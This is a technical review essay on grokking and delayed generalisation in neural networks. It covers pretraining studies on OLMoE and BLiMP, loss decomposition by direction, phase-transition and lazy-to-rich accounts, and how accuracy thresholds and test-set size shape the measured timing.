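Xu's networks learned three operations at three different times. A language model has far more to learn. In pretraining, it learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, and nobody has a list of the skills this involves. The average loss usually falls smoothly, but two very different processes could produce the same curve.

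Suppose the text contains 100 kinds of example, each with a loss that starts at 2 and reaches 0 by step 10,000. The losses could fall one after another, each within 100 steps, or they could all fall steadily over the full 10,000 steps.

| Step | Average loss in both cases | Staggered drops | Steady improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1.5 | 75 kinds at 2, 25 at 0 | All at 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 1.0 | 50 kinds at 2, 50 at 0 | All at 1.0 |
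| 7,500 | 0.5 | 25 kinds at 2, 75 at 0 | All at 0.5 |

Many staggered jumps can therefore add up to a smooth curve, but gradual learning can also produce one, so a smooth curve isn't evidence of hidden jumps. To tell the two cases apart, we need to measure the loss on each kind of example separately. Accuracy on single questions can't distinguish them, because an answer changes from wrong to right in one step in either case.

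### Delayed gains in a model with 7 billion parameters

In *Grokking in Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2026) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints. They used ten checkpoints between step 5,000 and step 1,100,000, about 120,000 steps apart. For each of four domains (maths, code, commonsense and chemistry), they took 10,000 passages from the training data and compared them with benchmark questions.

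Their preprint, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), gives the details of the comparison:

1. A passage counts as memorised from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays below a threshold and within 0.05 of its final value. Passages with the same starting checkpoint form a training group.
2. A test question counts as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly with at most one later error. Questions with the same starting checkpoint form a test group.
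3. A separate model scores how similar the texts in each training group are to those in each test group. An algorithm then pairs the groups one to one to make the total similarity as high as possible.

Li and colleagues found no single point at which the model memorised most passages or learned most questions. But in the four pairs of maths groups they plot, the model learned to answer the questions long after its loss on the matching passages had settled. The last column shows what the average delay would be if each training group were paired at random with a test group from one of the last nine checkpoints.

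| Training loss settles | Test questions come right | Delay in steps | Average delay with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 608,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 488,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 368,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 243,000 |

Long delays are unsurprising here, because most of the run remains after a group's loss settles early. The four delays average 335,000 steps, less than the 427,000 expected from random pairing. The trend is more informative, because random pairing would give shorter delays to groups that settle later, but the measured delays get longer. Li and colleagues attribute this to harder data. The test groups also become correct in the same order as their training groups settle. Random pairing would match the orders one time in 24, so this is weak evidence, especially as all four pairs come from one domain.

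Each test group contains only questions that became reliably correct at the same checkpoint, so its accuracy has to jump there. The abrupt rise that the preprint describes within each group, from near chance to perfect, is therefore not evidence of a sudden change in the model. Sorting questions this way would turn any gradual accuracy curve into a series of jumps.

"Memorised" also has a much weaker meaning here than in modular addition, where the training loss is close to zero. Li and colleagues set the loss threshold in each domain so that 20–25% of passages would count as memorised before the last checkpoint. For chemistry, they tried thresholds from 1.5 to 2.0. At a loss of 2.0, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only about 14%.

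The model may not have seen a passage before it is counted as memorised. OLMoE processed most of its training data only once, and by step 5,000 it had completed less than 1% of its training, so most passages in the first group were probably new to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might call a low loss on such passages generalisation. If so, the delay in the first row of the table is between two kinds of generalisation, not between memorisation and generalisation.

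Some test questions may have appeared in the training data. Li and colleagues removed the 10% that a detection method rated most likely to have appeared there, but the true overlap could be larger or smaller. They also fine-tuned every checkpoint on instructions or worked problems before testing it, because the raw model was poor at following instructions. The accuracy curve may therefore partly reflect how much each checkpoint gains from fine-tuning.

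### Routing patterns as a substitute for a test set

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Li and colleagues call the list of experts that do most of the work on a passage, layer by layer, its pathway. They propose two measures that need only training passages:

- **Pathway distance** is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into another's.
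- **Pathway consistency** describes how similar the router's choices are from one layer to the next.

After the loss on a group of passages had settled, their pathways continued to become more alike and more consistent across layers. Both measures followed benchmark accuracy closely. Across the four domains, its correlation with pathway distance was between −0.93 and −0.98, and with consistency between 0.92 and 0.99. For training loss, the correlation ranged from −0.07 to 0.79. (The printed formula for consistency gives higher values to less consistent routing, so the reported correlations presumably use the opposite sign.)

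These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each uses at most ten points, because it covers only the checkpoints after accuracy in a domain began its lasting rise. Over so few points, any two quantities that move steadily in one direction will be strongly correlated. The number of training steps might correlate just as strongly, so it would be a useful baseline.

Two further checks support the measures. The distance between maths and code passages showed no steady decline, so the fall within domains isn't just a general change in routing. Li and colleagues also found the same trends in a model with 55 million parameters that they trained themselves, without any fine-tuning. The measures may therefore be useful for following overall progress, but they haven't been shown to predict when a model will start to answer a particular group of questions correctly.

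### Grammar that comes right first in familiar phrases

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They sorted their test examples by what the training text contained and did no fine-tuning.

The test examples come from BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, for example by using "this sketch" or "this sketches". The model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues picked out the short phrase that contains the difference and the context needed to judge it. If either version of the phrase appeared word for word in the training text, they called the pair exposed. The exposed pairs stand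 in for a training set and the unexposed pairs for a test set.

They measured the delay between the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and the first with 80% accuracy on unexposed pairs. The table gives this delay for three runs of the 60-million-parameter model.

| Grammar point | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Delay in steps, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
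| Determiner and noun, second set | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Subject and verb, first set | 383 | 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, second set | 476 | 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 234 | 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
| Sentences beginning "There is" | 254 | 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

Muckatira and colleagues compared each delay with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes. They could measure 14 delays in the five sets other than the second determiner set, and 13 of these were longer than chance would readily explain. Their main analysis leaves out the second determiner set, which showed no delay. Counting it, five of six sets showed a delay. They had started with 67 sets and kept these six after they filtered out sets the model learned too early or not well enough.

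The underlying change looks gradual. In one run, accuracy on the unexposed "There is" pairs reached 70% at step 800 but didn't reach 80% until step 1,400. On the first determiner set, the average log-probability margin between the acceptable and unacceptable sentences rose from −2.34 at step 200 to +0.23 at step 500 and +3.12 at step 2,000. Accuracy rose from 17% to 70% and then 90%, as you would expect if more of the individual margins were passing zero.

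The exposed pairs differ from a memorised training set in several ways. The model never trains on choosing between two sentences, and the same grammatical rule may have appeared in many other phrases in its training text. The model also hasn't fitted that text, since the training loss was still falling, from 4.91 at step 600 to 4.00 at step 2,000. A pair counts as exposed even if its phrase first appears near the end of training. In the median run on the first subject and verb set, accuracy on exposed pairs reached 80% by step 300, when the model had processed at most 15% of the text.

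Word frequency might also explain the delay, because exposure isn't random. The words in phrases that occur in a sample of web text are probably more common than the words in phrases that don't, and a model may learn common words sooner. The random splits show that group size doesn't explain the delay, but they don't rule out word frequency.

The other two model sizes showed similar delays. The smallest model usually reached 80% on unexposed pairs before the largest did. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity may force it to find general patterns earlier. However, the largest model was also trained at half the learning rate, which alone could explain the difference.

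### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

Muckatira and colleagues group their examples by what the training text contains, without looking at how the model's accuracy on them changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) instead use an algorithm to group tokens whose losses change at similar times. They first split each token's loss into parts, because predicting one token may depend on several skills.

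Between two checkpoints, the parameters move by $\Delta\theta$. The resulting change in the loss on token $i$ is approximately

$$\Delta \ell_i \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla \ell_i\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

where $b$ runs over a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space. The first factor is how steeply the token's loss changes along direction $b$, and the second is how far the parameters moved that way. Kangaslahti and colleagues add a correction for curvature. They choose directions in which the training loss curves most sharply and keep those along which the average loss falls. Adding up the changes along one direction gives each token a separate loss curve for that direction.

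Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require a carry from the column to the right. Arithmetic gives the correct label for every digit. The table shows the highest share of carries in any group, and the share of groups whose curve bends most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened. They call these late bends hidden breakthroughs.

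| Curves used to group the digits | Carries in the purest group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split along random directions | 90% | 3% |
| Loss split along high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The carry result is good evidence that the method finds a real skill, because the labels don't depend on the grouping. Splitting by direction gives the algorithm more chances to find a pure group than ordinary loss does, but so does splitting by individual parameters, and that result is clearly worse.

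The evidence for abrupt changes is weaker. Every curve bends most sharply somewhere, and the definition sets no minimum size for the bend, so a fairly smooth curve can count as a breakthrough. The number of breakthroughs also depends heavily on which directions are used. Random directions are almost as good as high-curvature ones at separating carries, but they produce less than a tenth as many breakthroughs.

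A sudden drop in loss along one direction can also leave accuracy unchanged. If movement along one direction lowers a token's loss by 0.5 while movement along the others raises it by 0.5, the total loss stays the same and the model's answer may too. A breakthrough would explain a step in test accuracy only if it moved the total margins of many examples past zero at about the same time.

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that they could describe with one or two parts of speech. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Unlike the carries, these groups have no correct labels to check them against. Trying to describe random groups of the same size would show how often such simple descriptions arise by chance.

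### What carries over from small algorithmic tasks

The link between accuracy and crossing times holds for any test set, including a language benchmark. Among the small tasks, the closest parallel to pretraining is Charton's work on greatest common divisors, where the network also kept seeing new examples and learned separate skills at different times. Carrying digits in addition problems is similar to his divisors, since we can say in advance which examples need the skill.

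It is much less clear whether memorising and generalising circuits also compete during language-model pretraining. In modular addition, the network trains on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, whereas a language model that sees most passages once has much less opportunity to memorise them. The delays in OLMoE and on BLiMP don't show that a memorising circuit kept the model from giving the right answers, because neither study separates the logits into memorised and general parts.

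An experimenter could make the BLiMP comparison much closer to ordinary grokking by choosing half of the critical phrases at random and removing every training passage that contains any of them. The words in the two halves would then be equally common on average, and the model could memorise the remaining passages if they were repeated many times. If accuracy on the removed phrases still lagged behind accuracy on the others, and the lag grew with the number of repetitions, memorisation would be a more likely cause.

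Testing for hidden jumps requires grouping examples without using the curves being tested. One way is to group examples by their loss curves in one training run, then plot the same groups in a second run with a different random seed. Examples that share a skill should improve together again, even if the timing changes, whereas examples grouped because of noise in the first run should no longer improve together.

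## Whether the change is sudden: phase transitions, training regimes and the choice of measure

Researchers disagree about whether grokking is a sudden change. Some compare it to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, while others see the late rise in test accuracy as the visible end of a slow process. But they use "sudden" in at least four different senses.

| Meaning of "sudden" | How to check it | Example |
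|---|---|---|
| The rise is short compared with the delay | Divide the length of the rise by the wait before it | The invented jump, which takes 400 steps after a wait of 9,800 |
| The change gets sharper as the system grows | Repeat the experiment with larger networks or tasks | Linear regression, where accuracy rises more abruptly with 50 outputs than with one |
| The end result jumps when a setting changes slightly | Train many networks on slightly different amounts of data and compare their final accuracy | The two lookup tables when $\kappa$ is 2 or more, so that one table takes all the weight |
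| The change is abrupt on one measure only | Plot several measures of the same run | Amir's classifier, whose squared error falls by about 3% while accuracy goes from 0% to 100% |

A change can be sudden as the training set grows but gradual over training time. In the lookup-table example, a few extra training examples can determine whether final accuracy is 0% or 100%, yet the weights still move slowly during any single run.

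### A transition in data size, not in training time

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give a mathematical argument for a phase transition. They study one kind of two-layer network that learns a target with a linear part and a smaller cubic part, and another that learns modular addition. Both train by noisy gradient descent until they reach equilibrium, where the weights still fluctuate but their statistics no longer change. The theory describes only this end state, so it doesn't include training time.

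In equilibrium, each neuron has some overlap $\Phi$ with a useful feature of the target. The probability of a given overlap is roughly proportional to $e^{-dS(\Phi)}$, where $d$ is the size of the system and $S$ is a function that depends on the settings. Neurons gather where $S$ is lowest. If $S$ has one minimum at zero overlap and another at a useful overlap, the two groups of neurons have relative sizes of about

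$$\frac{\text{useful}}{\text{not useful}} \approx e^{-d\,(S_{\text{useful}} - S_{\text{zero}})}.$$

This formula shows why the change is sharper when $d$ is larger. If a change in the settings moves the difference in $S$ from +0.01 to −0.01, the share of useful neurons rises from 27% to 73% when $d$ is 100, but from 0.005% to 99.995% when $d$ is 1,000. Physicists call such a switch between two separate minima a first-order transition.

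For the cubic target, the important settings combine into one number,

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the noise, $d$ the number of inputs, $N$ the number of neurons and $\sigma_a^2$ a setting for the size of the output weights. The transition occurs when $u$ reaches about 30.2. Doubling the training set therefore has the same effect as halving $\sigma^2$.

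The experiment agrees well with this formula. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs and 700 neurons, the formula puts the transition at $\sigma^2 = 0.18$. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at around that noise level. The change was sharper in larger systems. A network with fixed random features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

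But the network's output changes gradually through the transition. When some neurons learn the useful feature, they reduce the remaining error, which weakens the pressure on the other neurons to do the same. So over a range of settings, neurons that have learned the feature coexist with neurons that haven't, and the first group grows gradually. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to vapour that condenses a few droplets at a time, because each droplet lowers the pressure on the remaining vapour.

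In their calculation for modular addition, the mixed phase begins when the noise strength drops to about 0.227 and ends at 0.175. Let $q$ be the fraction of the target that the network still misses, averaged over many trained networks. This fraction stays near 1 until the mixed phase begins, where its curve has a kink, and then falls gradually to 0.7 by the end of the phase.

The same calculation can't produce intermediate accuracy. The averaged output is $1-q$ times the target on every sum, so the right answer always scores $1-q$ higher than every wrong one. A classifier that picked the highest averaged output would get every sum right as soon as $q$ fell below 1. The calculation also uses the whole addition table as training data, so there are no unseen sums that could become correct at different times.

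Rubin and colleagues connect their result to ordinary grokking by noting that networks often respond similarly to more training and to more data. The analogy is reasonable, but their theory doesn't derive it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes further and credits them with finding a transition that happens as regularisation or training time increases. But Rubin and colleagues name sample size, noise and network width as the variables that drive the transition.

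A sudden transition as the training set grows affects which kind of network training ends with, but not necessarily how quickly a single run gets there, so it doesn't determine the shape of an accuracy curve. The closest measurements for modular addition come from the ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues, where final accuracy changed smoothly with training set size. Those results don't refute Rubin and colleagues, since networks of limited size would blur a sharp transition and a mixed phase could also look smooth.

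### From nearly fixed features to learned ones

A rival account does concern training time. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Tanishq Kumar, Blake Bordelon and colleagues argue that a network first fits its training data with the features it happens to start with, and only later learns better ones. While the weights $w$ stay close to their starting values $w_0$, the output is approximately

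$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0).$$

The gradient in this formula depends on the input but not on the current weights, so it acts as a fixed list of features. Training in this regime, which researchers call lazy, is much like training the fixed-feature classifiers described earlier. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$ controls how lazy the network is. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ so that the output at first changes at the same speed whatever $\alpha$ is. The weights then move only $1/\alpha$ as far. Early in training, doubling $\alpha$ therefore halves the change in the features, while the network fits the training data about as fast as before.

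Their main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a weighted sum of its inputs. The network's initial features are much better suited to linear functions. For example, with 100 inputs and a curvature setting of $\epsilon = 0.5$ in the neurons, their formulas imply that the initial features favour linear functions over most quadratic ones by a factor of 200. The network first fits the training data with a linear function that fails on new examples, and test loss rises. At around epoch 1,000 to 2,000, its weights begin to line up with the target, and test loss falls.

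This delay requires an intermediate amount of data. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 its training and test losses fell together. The delay grew continuously with $\alpha$ and disappeared when $\alpha$ was small. A worse match between the initial features and the target also lengthened the delay, but it led to a lower final test loss because the network had to learn better features.

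The same adjustment works in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, where grokking almost vanished at $\alpha = 0.15$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back. However, that transformer moved away from the lazy approximation early in training and still grokked late. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues conclude that a lazy start is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

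Their account explains the delay better than the shape of the rise. If a larger $\alpha$ slowed every part of feature learning by the same factor, the delay and the rise would lengthen in proportion, and the curve would shift right on a logarithmic time axis without changing shape. As with Amir's separate components, a pause at intermediate accuracy would require different test examples to depend on features that the network learns at different times. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues don't measure when the network begins to get individual test examples right.

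### Features that start to improve before test accuracy does

If training switched sharply from lazy to rich, features should barely change until test accuracy starts to rise. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Speeds of Learning* on modular addition, combining rearrangements of five objects, and parity with three relevant bits among 40. They split each network into an encoder, which produces the features, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns them into logits.

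They measure feature quality by the critical dimension. They group the encoder's outputs by correct answer, then project the groups onto random spaces with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions in which a linear classifier can separate the groups at least half the time. A lower value means the groups are easier to separate.

For every combination of task and architecture, critical dimension began to fall before test accuracy began to rise. By then, roughly 20–80% of the total fall had occurred on training examples and 5–50% on test examples. Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples better than the test examples. This bias was usually largest after the model had fit the training data but before test accuracy began to rise, and it then faded. It was much smaller in comparable runs that didn't grok.

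These results rule out a strict switch, but not a rapid acceleration. Suppose training stops when the rise ends, the rise takes up the last 10% of the epochs, and 20% of the improvement happens before it starts. The other 80% then happens in one-ninth of the time, so the features improve 36 times as fast during the rise as before it. If only 5% of the improvement comes early, which is the low end of the range for test examples, the difference in speed could be larger.

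The lazy-to-rich account doesn't strictly require a switch either, since the speed of feature learning varies continuously with $\alpha$. Chou and colleagues call their result a refinement of that account. The waves in Nanda and colleagues' transformer grow early, and refitted readouts succeed early in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's networks, which also suggests gradual change inside the network.

### Two time scales but only one visible rise

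A fast process followed by a slow one might seem to make test accuracy rise in two stages. Gning and Dohmatob's classifier is simple enough to check this. Its noise weights settle long before $\theta$, the weight on the one useful feature, moves far from its starting value $\theta_0$.

Gning and Dohmatob prove that if $\theta_0$ is small, the best test accuracy within the fast phase is 50% plus an amount proportional to $\theta_0$. Any higher accuracy has to wait for the slow phase. With $\rho$ noise features per training example, and $\rho$ below 1, accuracy at the end of the fast phase is approximately

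$$\text{training: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho + \theta_0/(1-\theta_0)}{\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}}\right), \qquad \text{test: } \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}\;\frac{\theta_0}{1-\theta_0}\right).$$

The table applies these formulas to noise weights that start with a total length of 1, as in their experiments.

| $\rho$ | $\theta_0$ | Test accuracy at the start | Training accuracy after the fast phase | Test accuracy after the fast phase |
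|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 99.9% | 50.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 54.0% | Over 99.9% | 51.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 61.8% | 96.1% | 90.1% |

In the first row, test accuracy peaks at about 50.5% during the fast phase and then falls back almost to chance, so the only visible rise comes in the slow phase. In the third row, test accuracy rises in two stages, quickly to 90% and then slowly. But training accuracy is only six points ahead of test accuracy by then, so few people would call it grokking.

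The model can't easily produce both a long delay and a pause in test accuracy partway through its rise. With $\rho = 0.9$, test accuracy would be 70% after the fast phase only if the useful weight started at 61% of its final value. But test accuracy would then start at 73%, so the fast phase would lower it.

The model changes smoothly during the slow phase, but test accuracy may show little of this change when there are almost as many noise features as training examples. One of their experiments had 395 noise features and 400 examples. For that setup, once the noise weights have adjusted, the formula gives a test accuracy of only 54% when $\theta$ is halfway to its final value of 1, so accuracy alone would hide about the first half of the learning. Accuracy then rises to 84% at $\theta = 0.9$ and 98% at $\theta = 0.95$.

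Gning and Dohmatob suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may come from a similar separation between fast and slow processes. Their model supports this only by analogy, because it is given the useful feature and only has to increase the weight on it. A network that learns parity or modular addition also has to find the feature.

### A late rise on handwritten digits

A network can also generalise late because of how the experimenter set up the training. For example, earlier researchers produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by multiplying the initial weights by more than four and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Test accuracy rose late, to about 80%.

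Chou and colleagues examined this case by fitting a new linear readout to the network's features at each stage, using the same training images. Before the late rise, the new readout's accuracy was falling and the critical dimension was increasing, so the features were getting worse. The network's own readout also had a much larger gap between training and test accuracy than the new one. When they removed the unusual settings, the delay and these problems disappeared.

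They conclude that the delayed rise came from a poorly adjusted readout on top of deteriorating features, and they call it spurious. They add that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, can reach nearly 98% on MNIST, but that comparison is fair only if the support vector machine was trained on the same 1,000 images. Their control removed both the large initial weights and the small training set, so it doesn't show which one caused the features to deteriorate.

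Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues removed the delay in the same example by reducing $\alpha$ to 0.0001 while keeping the large initial weights. They argue that large initial weights cause grokking by making the network lazy. In their two-layer polynomial network, doubling the initial weights has about the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by four.

The two explanations overlap, because a lazy network leaves most of the fitting to its readout. But a strictly lazy network would keep its features nearly fixed before the late rise, whereas Chou and colleagues found that the features got worse. Refitting the readout throughout training at several values of $\alpha$ would show whether the deterioration and the delay always disappear together.

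### When loss and accuracy disagree about the delay

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues prefer to study grokking through loss, because training optimises loss and accuracy can hide changes in it. In a run on addition modulo a small prime, training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when training loss was about 0.06. Test loss fell below that level between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, just as test accuracy began to rise. Until then, test accuracy had stayed at zero while test loss changed.

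They conclude that a delay in the loss implies a delay in accuracy, but not the reverse. Their regression example with an adjustable tolerance does show that accuracy can be delayed when the loss isn't. But a delay in the loss doesn't always imply a delay in accuracy. The table gives a counterexample, with invented margins for a two-class classifier that has fitted its training data by the second row.

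| Stage | Test margins | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Half at +1, half at −0.1 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Training data fitted | All at +0.1 | 0.64 | 100% |
| Much later | All at +5 | 0.007 | 100% |

Test loss rises while the classifier fits the training data, then falls much later, which matches their definition of grokking in loss. But test accuracy reaches 100% at the same time as training accuracy, and the late fall in loss comes entirely from the classifier becoming more confident in answers that were already right.

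Loss is therefore better for tracking whether the model is still learning, and accuracy is better for tracking whether its answers change, but neither measures how close the wrong answers are to becoming right.

### Averages and small test sets

Average test accuracy over several runs can rise in stages even if each network's accuracy rises in a single jump. Suppose ten networks each jump from 0% to 100%, the first at step 1,000, the second at step 2,000 and so on up to step 10,000. Their average accuracy rises by 10 percentage points every 1,000 steps and stays flat in between. With 100 networks whose jumps are spread evenly over the same period, the average would look like a steady rise.

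The median curve also has a plateau that none of the networks has. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, five of the ten networks are at 0% and five are at 100%, so the median, which averages the two middle values, is 50%. Plotting every run separately avoids this problem.

A small test set creates a different problem. If a network's true accuracy is 50%, the standard error of its score on 30 randomly chosen examples is

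$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}} \approx 0.09,$$

or about 9 percentage points. On 4,656 examples, it is about 0.7 points. Experimenters usually reuse the same test examples at every checkpoint, so much of this error shifts the whole curve up or down instead of making it jagged.

Small test sets can also produce false plateaus, because long gaps can occur by chance between the steps at which examples become correct. Suppose each test example becomes correct at a step chosen uniformly at random from 10,000. With 30 examples, the longest stretch in which no example becomes correct lasts about 1,300 steps on average. With 4,656 examples, it lasts about 19.

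In modular addition, the test set often includes every unseen sum, so there is no sampling error for that split. Individual sums can still have a large effect if the test set is small. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues trained one network on 90% of the sums modulo 23, leaving 53 for testing, so each test sum changes accuracy by almost two percentage points.

### How the threshold sets the date

Papers also use different rules to decide when grokking has occurred. Power and colleagues use 99% test accuracy and Xu uses 90%. Gning and Dohmatob record the first time accuracy reaches a chosen target, 95% in their experiments. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* requires three successive readings above its threshold.

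The choice of threshold makes little difference for a single smooth rise. The table uses Gning and Dohmatob's model with $\rho = 0.9$, a core strength of 0.01 and $\theta_0 = 0.01$.

| Threshold | 90% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at which the model reaches it | 2,970 | 3,100 | 3,210 | 3,270 |

Raising the accuracy threshold from 90% to 99% changes the measured time of grokking by only 10%. The choice of threshold matters far more when accuracy pauses partway, as in the invented example where it rises in steps.

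Whether a run counts as grokking can depend on the accuracy threshold. Adding weight decay of 0.0002 to the model in the table stops the useful weight at 0.8, and test accuracy levels off at about 91%, so the run counts as grokking with a threshold of 90% but not with one of 95%.

Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold protects against lucky scores. Suppose a network's true accuracy stays at 90%, but its errors fall on different examples each time it is checked on a 30-example test set. It passes a 95% threshold, by getting at least 29 right, on about 18% of checks. Over ten checks, it has an 87% chance of passing at least once, but only about a 4% chance of passing three times in a row. Real errors usually persist from one check to the next, so a single-reading rule would normally produce fewer false passes than this, and requiring three readings would help less.

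A sustained rule measures when reliable generalisation starts, while a single reading measures when the model first succeeds. These times can be far apart in unstable runs, such as those in which Hampton and colleagues saw accuracy fall back below 95%. Reporting both, along with the times at which accuracy passes 25%, 50% and 75%, would show any long pauses.

### What more experiments could settle

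Some of these disagreements are about definitions. Žunkovič and Ilievski call the end of the rise a phase transition because test error reaches zero at a kink, while Rubin and colleagues use the term for a switch between two kinds of equilibrium. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. Whether the MNIST example counts as grokking also depends on whether the word refers to the shape of a curve or to a particular cause. More data can help identify the cause, but can't determine which definition to use.

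Other disagreements are factual, such as whether generalising always means moving to a solution with smaller weights. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues show that it doesn't, with a network that groks modular addition without weight decay while the norm of its weights increases. Weight decay could still drive grokking in the transformers that Varma and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained.

Experiments could also test whether the rise gets sharper in training time as the system grows. Rubin and colleagues' experiment shows sharpening as the noise changes, which doesn't answer this question. An experimenter could train networks on addition with increasingly large prime moduli, adjust the width and other settings as Rubin and colleagues' theory prescribes, and measure how long each run takes to go from 10% to 90% test accuracy. If that time shrank towards zero as a fraction of the delay,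 grokking would resemble a phase transition in training time. If the fraction stayed about the same, larger systems would only be slower. The experimenter would have to include every run, because excluding those that rise in several stages, as Lin and Wang did for a different purpose, would make the rise look sharper than it usually is.
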